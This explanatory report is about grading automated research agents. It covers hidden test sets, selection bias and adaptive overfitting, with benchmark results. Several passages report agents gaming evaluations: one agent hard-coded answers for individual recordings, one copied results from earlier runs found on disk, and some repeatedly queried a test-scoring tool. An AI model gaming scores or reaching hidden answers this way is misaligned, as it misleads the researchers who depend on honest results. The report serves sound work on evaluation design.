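# Hidden tests and weighted composite scores for automated research agents

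## What does it mean to grade an automated research agent?

An automated research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and revises experiments with little or no human help. It might tune the training of a language model or look for a better way to forecast economic growth. Grading the agent means deciding how good its results are. Because an agent can finish a hundred experiments in a night, a program usually does the grading by computing a score. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which data to use for the score and how much of that data the agent can see.

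### The search loop

The simplest case in wide use is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small open-source project with three main files. `prepare.py` prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and it stays fixed. `train.py` contains the model, the optimiser and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` is a page of plain-English instructions that the human writes.

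The agent edits the training script, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and reads the score. It keeps the edit if the score has improved; otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else. This repeated cycle is the search loop, and it completes about 12 experiments an hour.

The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data:

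$$\text{bpb} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The $t_i$ are tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair when an edit changes the vocabulary. In one overnight run in March 2026, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

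Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported a longer run of 700 experiments over two days, which yielded 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied the same 20 changes to a larger model and found that it trained 11% faster. The second result is more reassuring because the loop had never optimised the larger model. Some critics told Karpathy that this was only AutoML, the older practice of automating the choice of model designs and settings. Kahn quotes the reply that here a language model was "writing arbitrary code". Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, draws the same contrast for statistics, between a conventional search, which picks from a fixed menu, and an agent, which searches over code. The reply to the critics is fair, but searching over code makes grading harder because code offers many more ways to improve a score, including ways that nobody would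 have listed in advance.

### Visible and hidden scores

Machine-learning researchers customarily divide data into three parts. They use training data to set the model's internal parameters, validation data to score and compare versions, and test data, which they set aside until the end, to grade the winning version. For a research agent, the validation score is normally the visible score, meaning the feedback it receives during its search. A hidden, or held-out, test uses data or tasks whose contents and scores the agent never sees. Karpathy's description of the loop mentions a validation score but no separate test.

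Grading the agent requires separate test data even though the model never trains on the validation data, because the search uses the validation data to decide whether to keep or revert each change. Each decision lets a little information about those data into the script, and after several hundred decisions the script may suit them in particular. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes a loop for building specialised models, warns of this "adaptive overfitting" in its own design, which uses one evaluation set for analysing errors, choosing models and deciding when to stop. It advises reserving a separate test set for the final report.

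Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, give the arrangement a formal definition. A task consists of a starting artifact $M_0$ (usually a codebase), an objective $O$, and two evaluators that apply the same objective to different evidence: $E_{\text{dev}}$, which the agent may consult freely, and $E_{\text{test}}$. If $A$ is the set of candidates the agent produces, the goal is to return

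$$M^{*} = \arg\max_{M' \in A} S_{\text{test}}(M')$$

on condition that $E_{\text{test}}$ never guides the exploration. So the agent has to maximise a quantity it cannot look at, using another that it can. Jin and colleagues add that some existing benchmarks for research agents have no clear split between the two.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what it was designed to measure once people optimise it as a target. To see why, we can write the visible score as $S = q + e$, where $q$ is the quality that matters and $e$ is everything else that affects the score: luck, quirks of the validation data, and loopholes in the scoring code. The agent's loop keeps any change that raises $S$. Early on, large gains in $q are available, so most of the changes it keeps are real improvements. As those run out, a growing share of the kept changes will be gains in $e$.

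For example, the last "kept improvement" on Karpathy's own progress chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137, as a commenter noticed in a Hacker News thread posted by simonpure. The seed only fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting parameters, so changing it teaches us nothing about training. In a later overnight run, seed 137 did not help. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), on a research loop for robot navigation, lists seed changes among the known ways in which single-score loops raise the metric without improving capability.

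Shin gives a fuller numerical example, in which the task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one. The visible score was the forecast error over 65 quarters up to the end of 2016. Three independent searches ran for about 200 experiments each. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored each final script on them once. The table gives the reduction in error relative to a simple average of the forecasts.

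| Search | Experiments | Visible improvement | Hidden improvement | Visible–hidden gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 8.7 points |
| Run 2 | 228 | 49.0% | 18.9% | 30.1 points |
| Run 3 | 201 | 19.2% | −8.9% | 28.1 points |

The visible–hidden gap is a solution's visible score minus its hidden-test score. Anyone who saw only the visible scores would prefer run 3 to run 1. On the later data, run 1 still beat the simple average, but run 3 did worse than it. Run 2 had the largest gap and was still the best on both samples. A large gap is therefore a reason to distrust the visible score, but it doesn't show that the solution is bad.

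This is one small example, and the hidden sample has only 36 quarters, including the pandemic. Dropping 2020 leaves the order of the three runs unchanged, but none beats the simple average by a statistically significant margin. Some of the shrinkage may come from a changed economy, since the improvement from the original human study's best combination rule also fell, from 8.4% to 2.6%.

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that points the same way. The experiment ran a rebuilt version of Karpathy's loop for 300 iterations on four language-model tasks, with separate evaluations that the agent could not see. On the task closest to Karpathy's, pretraining a small model, the loss the agent could see fell by 0.142 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the hidden loss fell by 0.058. Across the four tasks, 38% to 49% of the visible gain appeared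 on the hidden evaluations.

Those evaluations used different kinds of text and questions from the visible ones, so even a genuine improvement would have been smaller on them. A baseline in the same study helps estimate that loss. It picked edits at random from a pool that the language model had written at the start, and it didn't learn from results. On the pretraining task, it gained only 0.073 nats on the visible score but kept 78% of that, or 0.057 nats, on the hidden one. The full agent roughly doubled the visible gain but ended up with about the same hidden gain. On the other three tasks, the agent led the baseline by 4 to 6 percentage points on the visible score and, by the same arithmetic, by less than one point on the hidden score. Reporting only the visible scores would therefore have overstated the agent's advantage over random picking, though overfitting need not explain all of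 the difference, since larger gains might transfer less well in any case.

Agents can also raise a score without making the improvement it is meant to measure, which is called metric gaming. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) set two commercial coding agents to identify Quran verses in noisy transcripts, with the correct answers visible to them. One agent wrote answers to individual recordings into its program in all three of its runs.

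### Outcomes and judgements

All of these tasks can be graded by running the work, which isn't true of much research. A trained model's accuracy on a given set of questions can be measured, and so can a forecast's error, whatever anyone thinks of the method. But a human or machine has to judge the importance of a paper, the novelty of an idea, or the soundness of a plan that nobody has carried out, and those judgments need checking too.

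The two kinds of grade can be almost unrelated. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's benchmarks, cites one set of seven research competitions in which ratings of a method's novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with its measured effectiveness. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the novelty ratings wrong, since a new idea can fail. But it means that one kind of grade can't be used in place of the other.

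Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations into five levels by the strength of the claim they can support. The first and lowest level is surface plausibility, meaning that the output looks like research. The second is correctness on a defined task, the third is competence supported by evidence about the process, and the fourth is performance that agrees with human judgement or practical benefit. The fifth is a genuine scientific contribution. They place most of the evaluations they classify at the second level and describe the fifth as a direction for future work.

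This report mainly covers outcome-graded work, because most of the measurement has been done there and the hidden test has a clear meaning. Such work can still need a reader's judgment. Shin's instructions asked for a way to tune one particular combination method and said "Do not try to combine with other methods", though they also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. Run 3 stayed closest to the assignment and failed on the later data. Run 2 was the most accurate, but it had built a different method based on ranking the forecasters. The error score shows which run forecast better, but a reader has to judge whether run 2 did the job it was given.

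### From Kaggle to agents

Hidden tests were used for people who iterate against a score long before research agents existed. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, splits each test set into public and private rows, then releases them shuffled together without the answers. Competitors submit predictions for every row without knowing which are public. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows their scores on the public rows. The final ranking is based on the private rows. In the terms used above, the public leaderboard is a visible score and the private rows are a hidden test.

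Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) brought this arrangement to agents with *MLE-bench*, which packages 75 past Kaggle competitions as tasks that an agent can attempt offline and compares the agent's submissions with the original human competitors' results. They used the private leaderboard because they had found that Kaggle submissions sometimes overfit to the public one. Human competitors could often make up to five submissions a day, while Karpathy's loop scores about 12 attempts an hour, so the case for a hidden portion is, if anything, stronger for agents.

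### Why one number, and what lies behind it

A search loop needs a single number because it either keeps or reverts each edit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of Karpathy's loop to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous". Suppose an edit raises accuracy by one point and makes training 10% slower. The loop can't determine whether to keep that edit until someone has decided how much speed a point of accuracy is worth.

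People who compare systems also want a single number. Each competition in MLE-bench has its own metric, and the raw scores are hard to combine, so Chan and colleagues report the share of attempts that would have earned a Kaggle medal. The best system of 2024 scored 16.9%. By June 2026, Jin and colleagues reported 86.36% on MLE-Bench Lite, the easier part of the benchmark. The two figures are not directly comparable, but a single number makes progress easy to follow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also values public leaderboards because they let it compare agents' contributions with years of human ones on contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible.

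The single score usually combines several measurements. Even bits per byte, the score in Karpathy's loop, reflects more than one thing. Training stops after five minutes, so an edit can lower the score by making the model learn more from each example or by making the code run faster, and the score does not separate the two. The score also depends on the hardware, so Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable.

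Other designs state the extra measurements openly. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran search loops on three training tasks. In one, the score was the time needed to train an image classifier, but a run counted only if average accuracy reached 96%. This is a gate, a requirement that disqualifies any solution that fails it, however good its score. Another task limited size to 16 megabytes and time to ten minutes. Of 1,197 trials across the three tasks, the agents kept 45, and 592 were valid but brought no improvement. The remaining 560 produced no eligible score because they crashed, ran over a limit or missed the accuracy requirement.

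The final results were a 0.81% reduction in bits per byte, a 38.7% rise in a language-model benchmark score and a 4.59% cut in training time. Averaging the three percentages gives 14.7%, nearly all of it from the benchmark score. This average is a poor measure of the agents' performance, so evaluators rescale results before averaging them.

Adding measurements together raises a similar problem. Askarbekuly and colleagues scored their agents on the sum of three errors: naming the wrong verses, dividing the transcript wrongly between verses, and failing to reject recordings that contained no recitation. This sum is a composite score, one number computed from several components, and it gives each component the same nominal weight. Of the 258 recordings in the dataset, 254 were recitations, so the third component depended on the other four.

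## How does a hidden test grade an agent's work?

To run a hidden test, the evaluator has to split the data, keep one part out of the agent's reach, save what the agent submits, score it where the agent can't interfere, decide what to tell the agent, and choose in advance which of perhaps hundreds of submissions will count. Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) handle these steps differently, so two scores labeled "held-out" can mean different things.

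### From the split to the grade

Kaggle often keeps a contest's test answers secret after the contest closes, so Chan and colleagues frequently had to build new test sets for MLE-bench. They usually moved 10% of the original training data into the new test set and gave the agent the rest. They then checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets.

The human results still come from the original contests, so an MLE-bench medal compares an agent's score on one test set with people's scores on another. The medal rules are Kaggle's. An agent earns a bronze by placing in the top 40% if fewer than 250 teams entered, in the top 100 if 250 to 999 did, and in the top 10% in larger contests. Chan and colleagues expect the scores to be comparable, especially on average. That seems reasonable, but a solution close to a threshold could win or miss a medal depending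 on which test set is used.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *MLRC-Bench*, a benchmark of seven tasks from competitions at machine-learning conferences, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data or making a trained model forget some of what it learned. They used the organisers' own test set where they could. Where they had to make a new split, they reran the top human solution on it, so that the agent's and the human's solutions were tested on the same data. On their scale, a simple baseline scores 0 and the top human solution 100.

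The best agent tested, which used an early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, averaged 9.3. Scores can fall below zero. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first or tied for first among five agents on four of the seven tasks, but it scored −94.7 on the forgetting task, which pulled its average down to −5.2.

The hidden part of the split has to stay out of the agent's workspace. MLRC-Bench relies on file permissions. The agent can change only the folder that holds its method, can read but not edit the evaluation scripts, and can't see the test files during development. A stricter arrangement uses a second container, an isolated software environment with its own files. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Meta whose solutions go to such a container for scoring. The agent gets back a number and never sees the correct answers.

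Results from earlier runs can leak to an agent too. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) report in *ResearchGym* that a coding agent in an early trial searched the disk, found folders from previous runs and copied their results. They isolated the workspaces before the final runs.

Isolation can't help if the test was in the model's training data, which is one form of contamination. MLE-bench is exposed to this because its contests are public. In early experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 base model could reproduce several rows of data from Kaggle's Titanic contest when given the first few. To check whether memorization inflated the results, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 task descriptions to disguise where they came from. The medal rate of an agent using GPT-4o went from 8.5% to 8.4%. That is reassuring about GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but is weak evidence about models trained since.

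While the agent works, the evaluator saves snapshots of its output so that the work can be graded as it stood at any moment. MLRC-Bench stores a snapshot of the code after every change and records the development score (its name for the visible score) whenever the agent runs an evaluation. Chan and colleagues graded hourly snapshots from a GPT-4o agent that had 100 hours per contest instead of the usual 24. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, but the number of medals fell in some hours because the agent had replaced a good solution with a worse one that it thought was better.

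The evaluator then runs the saved copy in a fresh environment. Otherwise the score could depend on something the agent left behind, such as an altered software library or a file of stored results.

The evaluator must also choose what feedback to give the agent. MLE-bench's checking tool checks only whether a submission file is valid. The agent can use it as often as it likes but never gets a score from it, so to see a score, it has to set aside some training data and evaluate its own work on that. In AIRA2, the evaluator chooses a fixed set of validation data and returns the agent's score on it.

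Finally, the evaluator must set a rule for which submission counts before anyone sees a test score. MLRC-Bench takes the snapshot with the best development score and runs only that one on the hidden test. If the evaluator instead graded every snapshot on the hidden test and reported the best score, the result would suffer from selection bias, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that snapshot is.

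Repeated runs raise the same issue. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues report the best of eight trials for each agent, which reintroduces selection unless the development score also picks the trial. MLE-bench's best system in 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts at each contest, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of contests. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of benchmarks, note that the two figures are relevant to different practical questions. A user with eight finished solutions and no access to the hidden grades wouldn't know which one to keep.

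### What exactly is hidden?

The most common choice of hidden test data is fresh examples from the same source, as in MLE-bench's rebuilt test sets. A random split keeps everything else equal, so if a solution does much worse on the hidden part, the likely explanations are overfitting and chance. But a solution that exploits a quirk in the data, such as a camera that photographed only the sick patients, will still pass because both parts share the quirk.

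A new dataset removes many of the shared quirks. He et al. used one in their rebuilt version of Karpathy's loop. A new task format removes even more. For example, if an agent has improved a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, the hidden test might require written answers. But a drop in the score is then harder to interpret, because the agent may have overfitted or the new task may just leave less room for improvement.

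Sometimes it makes sense to hide a whole case. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gave a coding agent the results of six AI models on 107 computer-use tasks. The agent had to develop a method for choosing 32 of the tasks and predicting a model's score on all 107 from its scores on those 32. For the visible score, the evaluator fitted each method to five of the models and measured its prediction error on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. The hidden case was a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw.

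Over 34 candidate methods, the visible error, measured on six models whose scores were already known, fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had learned nothing useful about predicting a new model. Leaving out one model at a time is a reasonable way to validate a single method, but it failed here because the agent kept revising its methods in response to the result.

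Later data is the natural hidden test for forecasts, and Shin used growth figures for 2017 to 2025 this way. Shin added them only after the searches, so the workspace contained no hidden file for an agent to find. On the later data, the two runs that held up also beat the best methods from the original human study, which makes their success a little more convincing than a comparison with the simple average alone.

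Shin points out that the design is weakened if the language model's training data already covers the later period, as it may. A model trained on text about the 2020 recession could favour methods that would have coped with it, even without deliberate cheating, so Shin treats the holdout as a guardrail and not as proof. A stricter version would lock the final script now and score it on figures published afterwards, though collecting enough quarterly data would take years.

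### Grading over 24 hours

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, grades agents throughout a 24-hour run, because a single grade at the end wouldn't show how quickly an agent found its solution or whether it made the solution worse in the last few hours. Its 29 machine-learning research tasks include speeding up text generation on ordinary processors and speeding up video generation by reusing earlier predictions.

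The agent has no internet access and can submit any number of times. The exam saves each submission and grades it in a fresh container, then returns the validation score, any error messages and the time remaining. When a submission sets a new validation record, the exam also scores it on hidden tests but never shows the agent the result. Because the tasks use different units, the exam converts each raw score into a reward between 0 and 1. A trivial baseline gets 0, and a strong reference solution typically gets 0.5.

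The main measure is the average hidden reward over the run, which Bespoke Labs calls the area under the AutoResearch curve, or AUARC:

$$\text{AUARC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\Delta t_i$$

Here $T$ is the length of the run, $\Delta t_i$ is the length of the $i$-th interval between validation records, and $r_i$ is the hidden reward of the submission that holds the record during that interval. An early improvement counts more than a late one because it applies to more of the run.

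Suppose two agents have the following hidden rewards, and that both count as zero until their first submission after an hour.

| Hours | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4–6 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 6–8 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 8–24 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Over 24 hours, agent A averages $(5 \times 0.50 + 18 \times 0.55)/24 = 0.517$ and agent B averages $(3 \times 0.30 + 4 \times 0.45 + 16 \times 0.65)/24 = 0.546$, so B wins. If the exam had stopped after 12 hours, A would have won by 0.483 to 0.442. B has the better solution from hour 8 on, but its average doesn't catch up until hour 17.

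The hidden reward can also fall. Suppose A's submission at hour 6 set a new validation record but earned only 0.40 on the hidden test. That submission would still count because it had the best validation score, and A's 24-hour average would drop to 0.404.

The two leading models followed much the same pattern as A and B. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often started with a strong solution and had the higher hidden reward for about the first three hours. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead after that, on average, but took until about hour 22 to gain a narrow lead in AUARC. A 12-hour exam would therefore probably have ranked Astra first. Both rankings are valid, and which is more useful depends on whether someone needs a result within hours or can leave an agent running for days.

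Bespoke Labs built the exam, chose the software that runs the models as agents, and ran the tests, so all of these results are its own. To check whether the software mattered, it compared its standard setup with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, on five tasks over 12 hours. The two models it tested stayed in the same order. This is useful but fairly limited evidence for a ranking in which first place depends on a narrow margin.

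Agents kept improving on the hidden tests throughout the 24 hours. Models that submitted more often didn't tend to do better. Across the models' averages, the number of submissions had a weak negative correlation with the hidden score (−0.26).

Bespoke Labs also condensed lessons from earlier runs into a one-sentence hint and gave it to agents on a much shorter run. On 22 tasks, the hint raised the average hidden reward of Claude Opus 5 from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 after a full-length run. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, the hint raised it from 0.403 to 0.447, compared with 0.449 after a full run. The hint therefore gave Opus about 70% of the gain from a full run and gave Muse nearly all of it. Because these rewards come from hidden tests, the lessons were mostly about the problem rather than quirks of the validation data.

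### How well do agents choose their final solution?

When the final submission is chosen by validation score, a worse solution can be picked over a better one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues recount that in 2025 experiments with AIRA-dojo, a predecessor of AIRA2, choosing the final solution by test score instead would have raised the rate of Kaggle medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real participant could do this, because the test scores are hidden, but the comparison shows how often the agents had already produced a medal-winning solution and then submitted something else. Most of the loss came from this final choice. For two of the four agents, using test scores to guide the whole search gave no further benefit.

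Hambardzumyan and colleagues attributed misleading validation scores to the way agents evaluated their own work, after testing the more obvious explanation that the search had overfit by using the validation data too often. In the older setup, agents wrote their own validation code, chose their own splits and reported their own scores. A solution could look good because of a lucky split or get a perfect score because of a bug, and the search would then build on the wrong one.

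Their alternative fixes the split once for every solution. The agent trains on 80% of the labelled data, another 10% guides the search, and the last 10% is only for choosing the final submission. The agent can't see the correct answers for either of the smaller parts, and all scoring happens outside its workspace. They compared the two setups on 30 MLE-bench contests, using the average percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human competitors that a solution beats. With self-reported scores, the agent's average was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the fixed split, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

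Choosing the final solution on the untouched 10% made very little difference, whereas it should have helped noticeably if the search had overfitted the 10% that guided it. Choosing by the test score would have added only about four percentile points. This is good evidence that noisy, inconsistent measurement caused most of the earlier trouble, but the comparison changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that real overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

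A fixed, external score isn't always enough, however. The searches in *cua-speedrun* and in Shin's third run both had one, and both found solutions that failed on the hidden data. This may be because the visible samples were small, with six models in one case and 65 quarters in the other. Kaggle contests usually offer far more data, so a search is less likely to find a solution that scores well by chance.

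*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (September 2026) again found a gap between the solutions that agents chose and the best ones they had produced, especially when successive attempts shared little information. When the test score was used to pick the solution, independent attempts gave the best results of the methods compared. Stricter instructions about validation slightly improved the agent's own choices but lowered the quality of the best solution available. The study had too few runs to draw firm conclusions. Its untested hypothesis is that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods among the candidates, not with the number of submissions. That would fit the AIRA2 result, since scores from different validation methods aren't really comparable.

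### Hidden in name only

A test is hidden only if the agent can't obtain its score, and some benchmarks described as using held-out data don't meet this condition. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's performance as its best result on "the held-out test set" over all iterations. The agents run the evaluation files themselves. These files are read-only, so an agent can't tamper with the scoring, but it can still read the score. Each agent has up to 100 steps in each of three rounds, and the best round counts, so the final result is the highest of up to 300 visible scores. This describes the February 2026 version; a successor from May 2026 has 18 tasks instead of eight and a different design.

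In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues took five recent papers and removed each paper's own method, keeping the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods it was compared with. The agent has to invent a method at least as good as the one removed. To stop it from looking up the answer, they limited web searches to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses related to the papers. But the agent can run the grading script whenever it wants, so its score is not hidden.

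In that study, an agent using GPT-5 beat the supplied older methods in only one of 15 runs. That run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, also beat the paper's own method on the average of two measures. The agent scored 0.589 on one measure, against 0.463 for the paper's method, but 0.525 on the other, where even the older method scored 0.573. The agent's access to the grader is less of a problem for comparing it with people, because human researchers who work on public benchmarks can usually see their test results too. But it means that nobody has tested the new method on data that wasn't used to develop it.

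Agents don't necessarily exploit access to a scoring tool. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes 4,800 runs in which agents could call a tool that scored their work against the test answers. In most runs, they rarely used it. The study flagged 210 runs (4.4%) as likely hill-climbing, meaning that the agent used the tool to search for a better score. It flagged a run if the agent called the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeat calls followed file edits with no code run in between. In the most extreme of these runs, agents called the tool up to 111 times.

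Removing the flagged runs barely changed the results. For one of the two models, the pooled score was 0.822 without the tool, 0.923 with it, and 0.922 with it after removing the flagged runs. For the other, the scores were 0.865, 0.889 and 0.878. So most of the benefit came from runs that were not flagged. An agent can learn from a single call that its approach is broken while it still has time to fix it, whereas a properly hidden test would have given it a low score. To measure how well agents do without that help, an evaluator has to make sure that no command the agents can run returns a number computed from the test answers.

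## How much can scores be trusted after hundreds of attempts?

Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods, each of which answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time. An evaluator scores each method on its own random sample of 200 questions. The scores will differ by chance, and the highest will be around 59%. Reporting that as a nine-point improvement over guessing would be wrong, even if the scoring code worked and nobody cheated. An agent running 12 experiments an hour makes 150 attempts in about half a day.

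### The best of 150

Two quantities determine the size of this selection bias. One is the standard error of a score, meaning the typical size of its chance error. For a method with accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 3.54 percentage points here. The other is $\kappa_K$, the average value of the largest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 150 draws it is about 2.65, so the best score is too high by about

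$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 2.65 \times 3.54 \approx 9.4 \text{ points.}$$

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of attempts, again with methods that are right half the time.

| Attempts | Bias in standard errors | Bias with 200 questions | Bias with 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 6.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 9.4 points | 1.9 points |
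| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.5 points | 2.3 points |

Going from 16 attempts to 1,000 less than doubles the selection bias, while using 25 times as many questions cuts it to a fifth. An evaluator worried about this bias will usually gain more from a bigger test set than from limiting attempts.

In a real search, some methods are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026) give a formula for that part in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If the methods' true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ and their scores have independent chance errors with a standard deviation of $e$, then on average the fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average method is real. If $s$ and $e$ were both 3.54 points in the example, the winner would lead the average by about 13 points, and half of that would be real. Picking the top scorer would still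 be a good decision, but its score would be a bad estimate of its true accuracy.

The example also gave every method its own questions, whereas a search loop normally uses the same ones each time. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, all the scores go up together, which doesn't help one method beat another. Only the luck that differs between methods produces selection bias. For equally accurate methods, this part depends on $a$, the share of questions on which two methods get the same result (both right or both wrong), and the bias becomes roughly

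$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{2n}}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, the value for unrelated methods that are right half the time, this gives the original 9.4 points. With $a = 0.85$ it gives 5.1 points, and with $a = 0.95$ about 3.

Agreement of 85% is realistic. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Pairs of models got the same result on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Successive versions of a script that an agent is editing may well agree even more. But small edits tend to bring small real gains, so a bias of three points can still exceed the improvement the agent is looking for.

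### Bias in working loops

Hu and Tang measured the problem in loops where small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model saw some of its failures and proposed four rewrites. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang checked accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions in the fixed set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

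After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting. This makes the bias worse, because a harmful rewrite has to be lucky to get accepted. For example, if a rewrite is truly one standard error worse than the current instruction, its measured effect is right on average. But when it appears to be an improvement, its effect is overstated by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

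When a rewrite wins partly by luck, later rewrites have to beat its inflated score on the same questions, so the loop may also reject some real improvements. Consistent with this, Hu and Tang found that changes accepted later in a run were less overstated than their model predicted for fresh questions (5.2 points against 9.7 with 16 questions). They couldn't establish how much real progress the loops lost as a result.

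They also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, including significance tests and a second check on half of the questions. None reliably led to higher accuracy at the end of a run than simply keeping whatever scored better. Measuring the gain separately, by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used, did remove the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A small hidden test can therefore correct the average gain over many runs, but it is a fairly poor measure of the gain in any one run.

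### Attempts that build on earlier scores

If the list of methods is chosen in advance, a statistical guarantee follows in three steps. It assumes that the test items are drawn independently from the population of interest and that each item's score is between 0 and 1.

First, take one method. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that its score on $n$ items differs from its true average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Second, take $M$ methods. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $M$ times as large, whether or not they share test items. Third, choose an acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$, set $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to it, and solve for $\varepsilon$:

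$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 5,000 items and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.9 points for one method and 3.3 points for 1,000 methods. The 3.3-point margin covers all 1,000 scores at once, so it holds for whichever method the agent picks, including the one with the best score.

But in a search loop, each attempt depends on the scores of earlier ones, which can inflate scores far more than picking the best of a fixed list. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many sheets of random yes-or-no answers, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each item. With 4,000 test items and 500 random sheets, the best single sheet would score about 52.4% and the vote about 58%, though both would score 50% on new items.

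The vote scores so well because each surviving sheet contains a little information about the correct answers, and voting combines it. In general, this kind of attack can produce a bias that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions, compared with $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$ when the submissions are fixed in advance.

Adaptive data analysis, the field that studies this problem, largely began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014). The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for every attempt, but a loop with 700 attempts and 5,000 test items would then have seven items per attempt. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding random noise to each answer allows much more reuse of the same data. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to answer $m$ questions accurately grows in proportion to $m$ if the evaluator returns exact averages, but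 roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$ with suitable noise. The noise hides the influence of any single test item, so the analyst can't tailor a method to that item.

A second approach is to count the sequences of feedback the agent could have received. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that this extends the formula above to adaptive searches. If the agent's training data and random seeds are fixed, each sequence leads to one final method, so $M$ possible sequences lead to at most $M$ final methods. This list of methods doesn't depend on the validation data, which only determine which one the agent reaches. The formula therefore still holds, with $M$ now standing for the number of possible feedback sequences.

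The margin depends heavily on how much feedback the agent gets. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts on 5,000 yes-or-no items. If it sees its exact score each time, there are 5,001 possible scores per attempt, so $M = 5{,}001^{50}$ and the margin is 20.7 points. If it learns only whether the attempt was an improvement, $M$ is at most $2^{50}$ and the margin is 6.2 points. These margins hold even for the worst possible search, and the error in most searches will be much smaller.

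### Telling the agent less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Someone running the voting attack would learn almost nothing from most of the random sheets. The leaderboard's worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, although it shrinks more slowly as the test set size $n$ grows, like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

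They also built a version that sets its own margin with a statistical test and replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. No submission in the top ten moved by more than two places. This shows that the Ladder did little harm to an honest contest, but not that it would have prevented overfitting, because there was very little overfitting in that contest.

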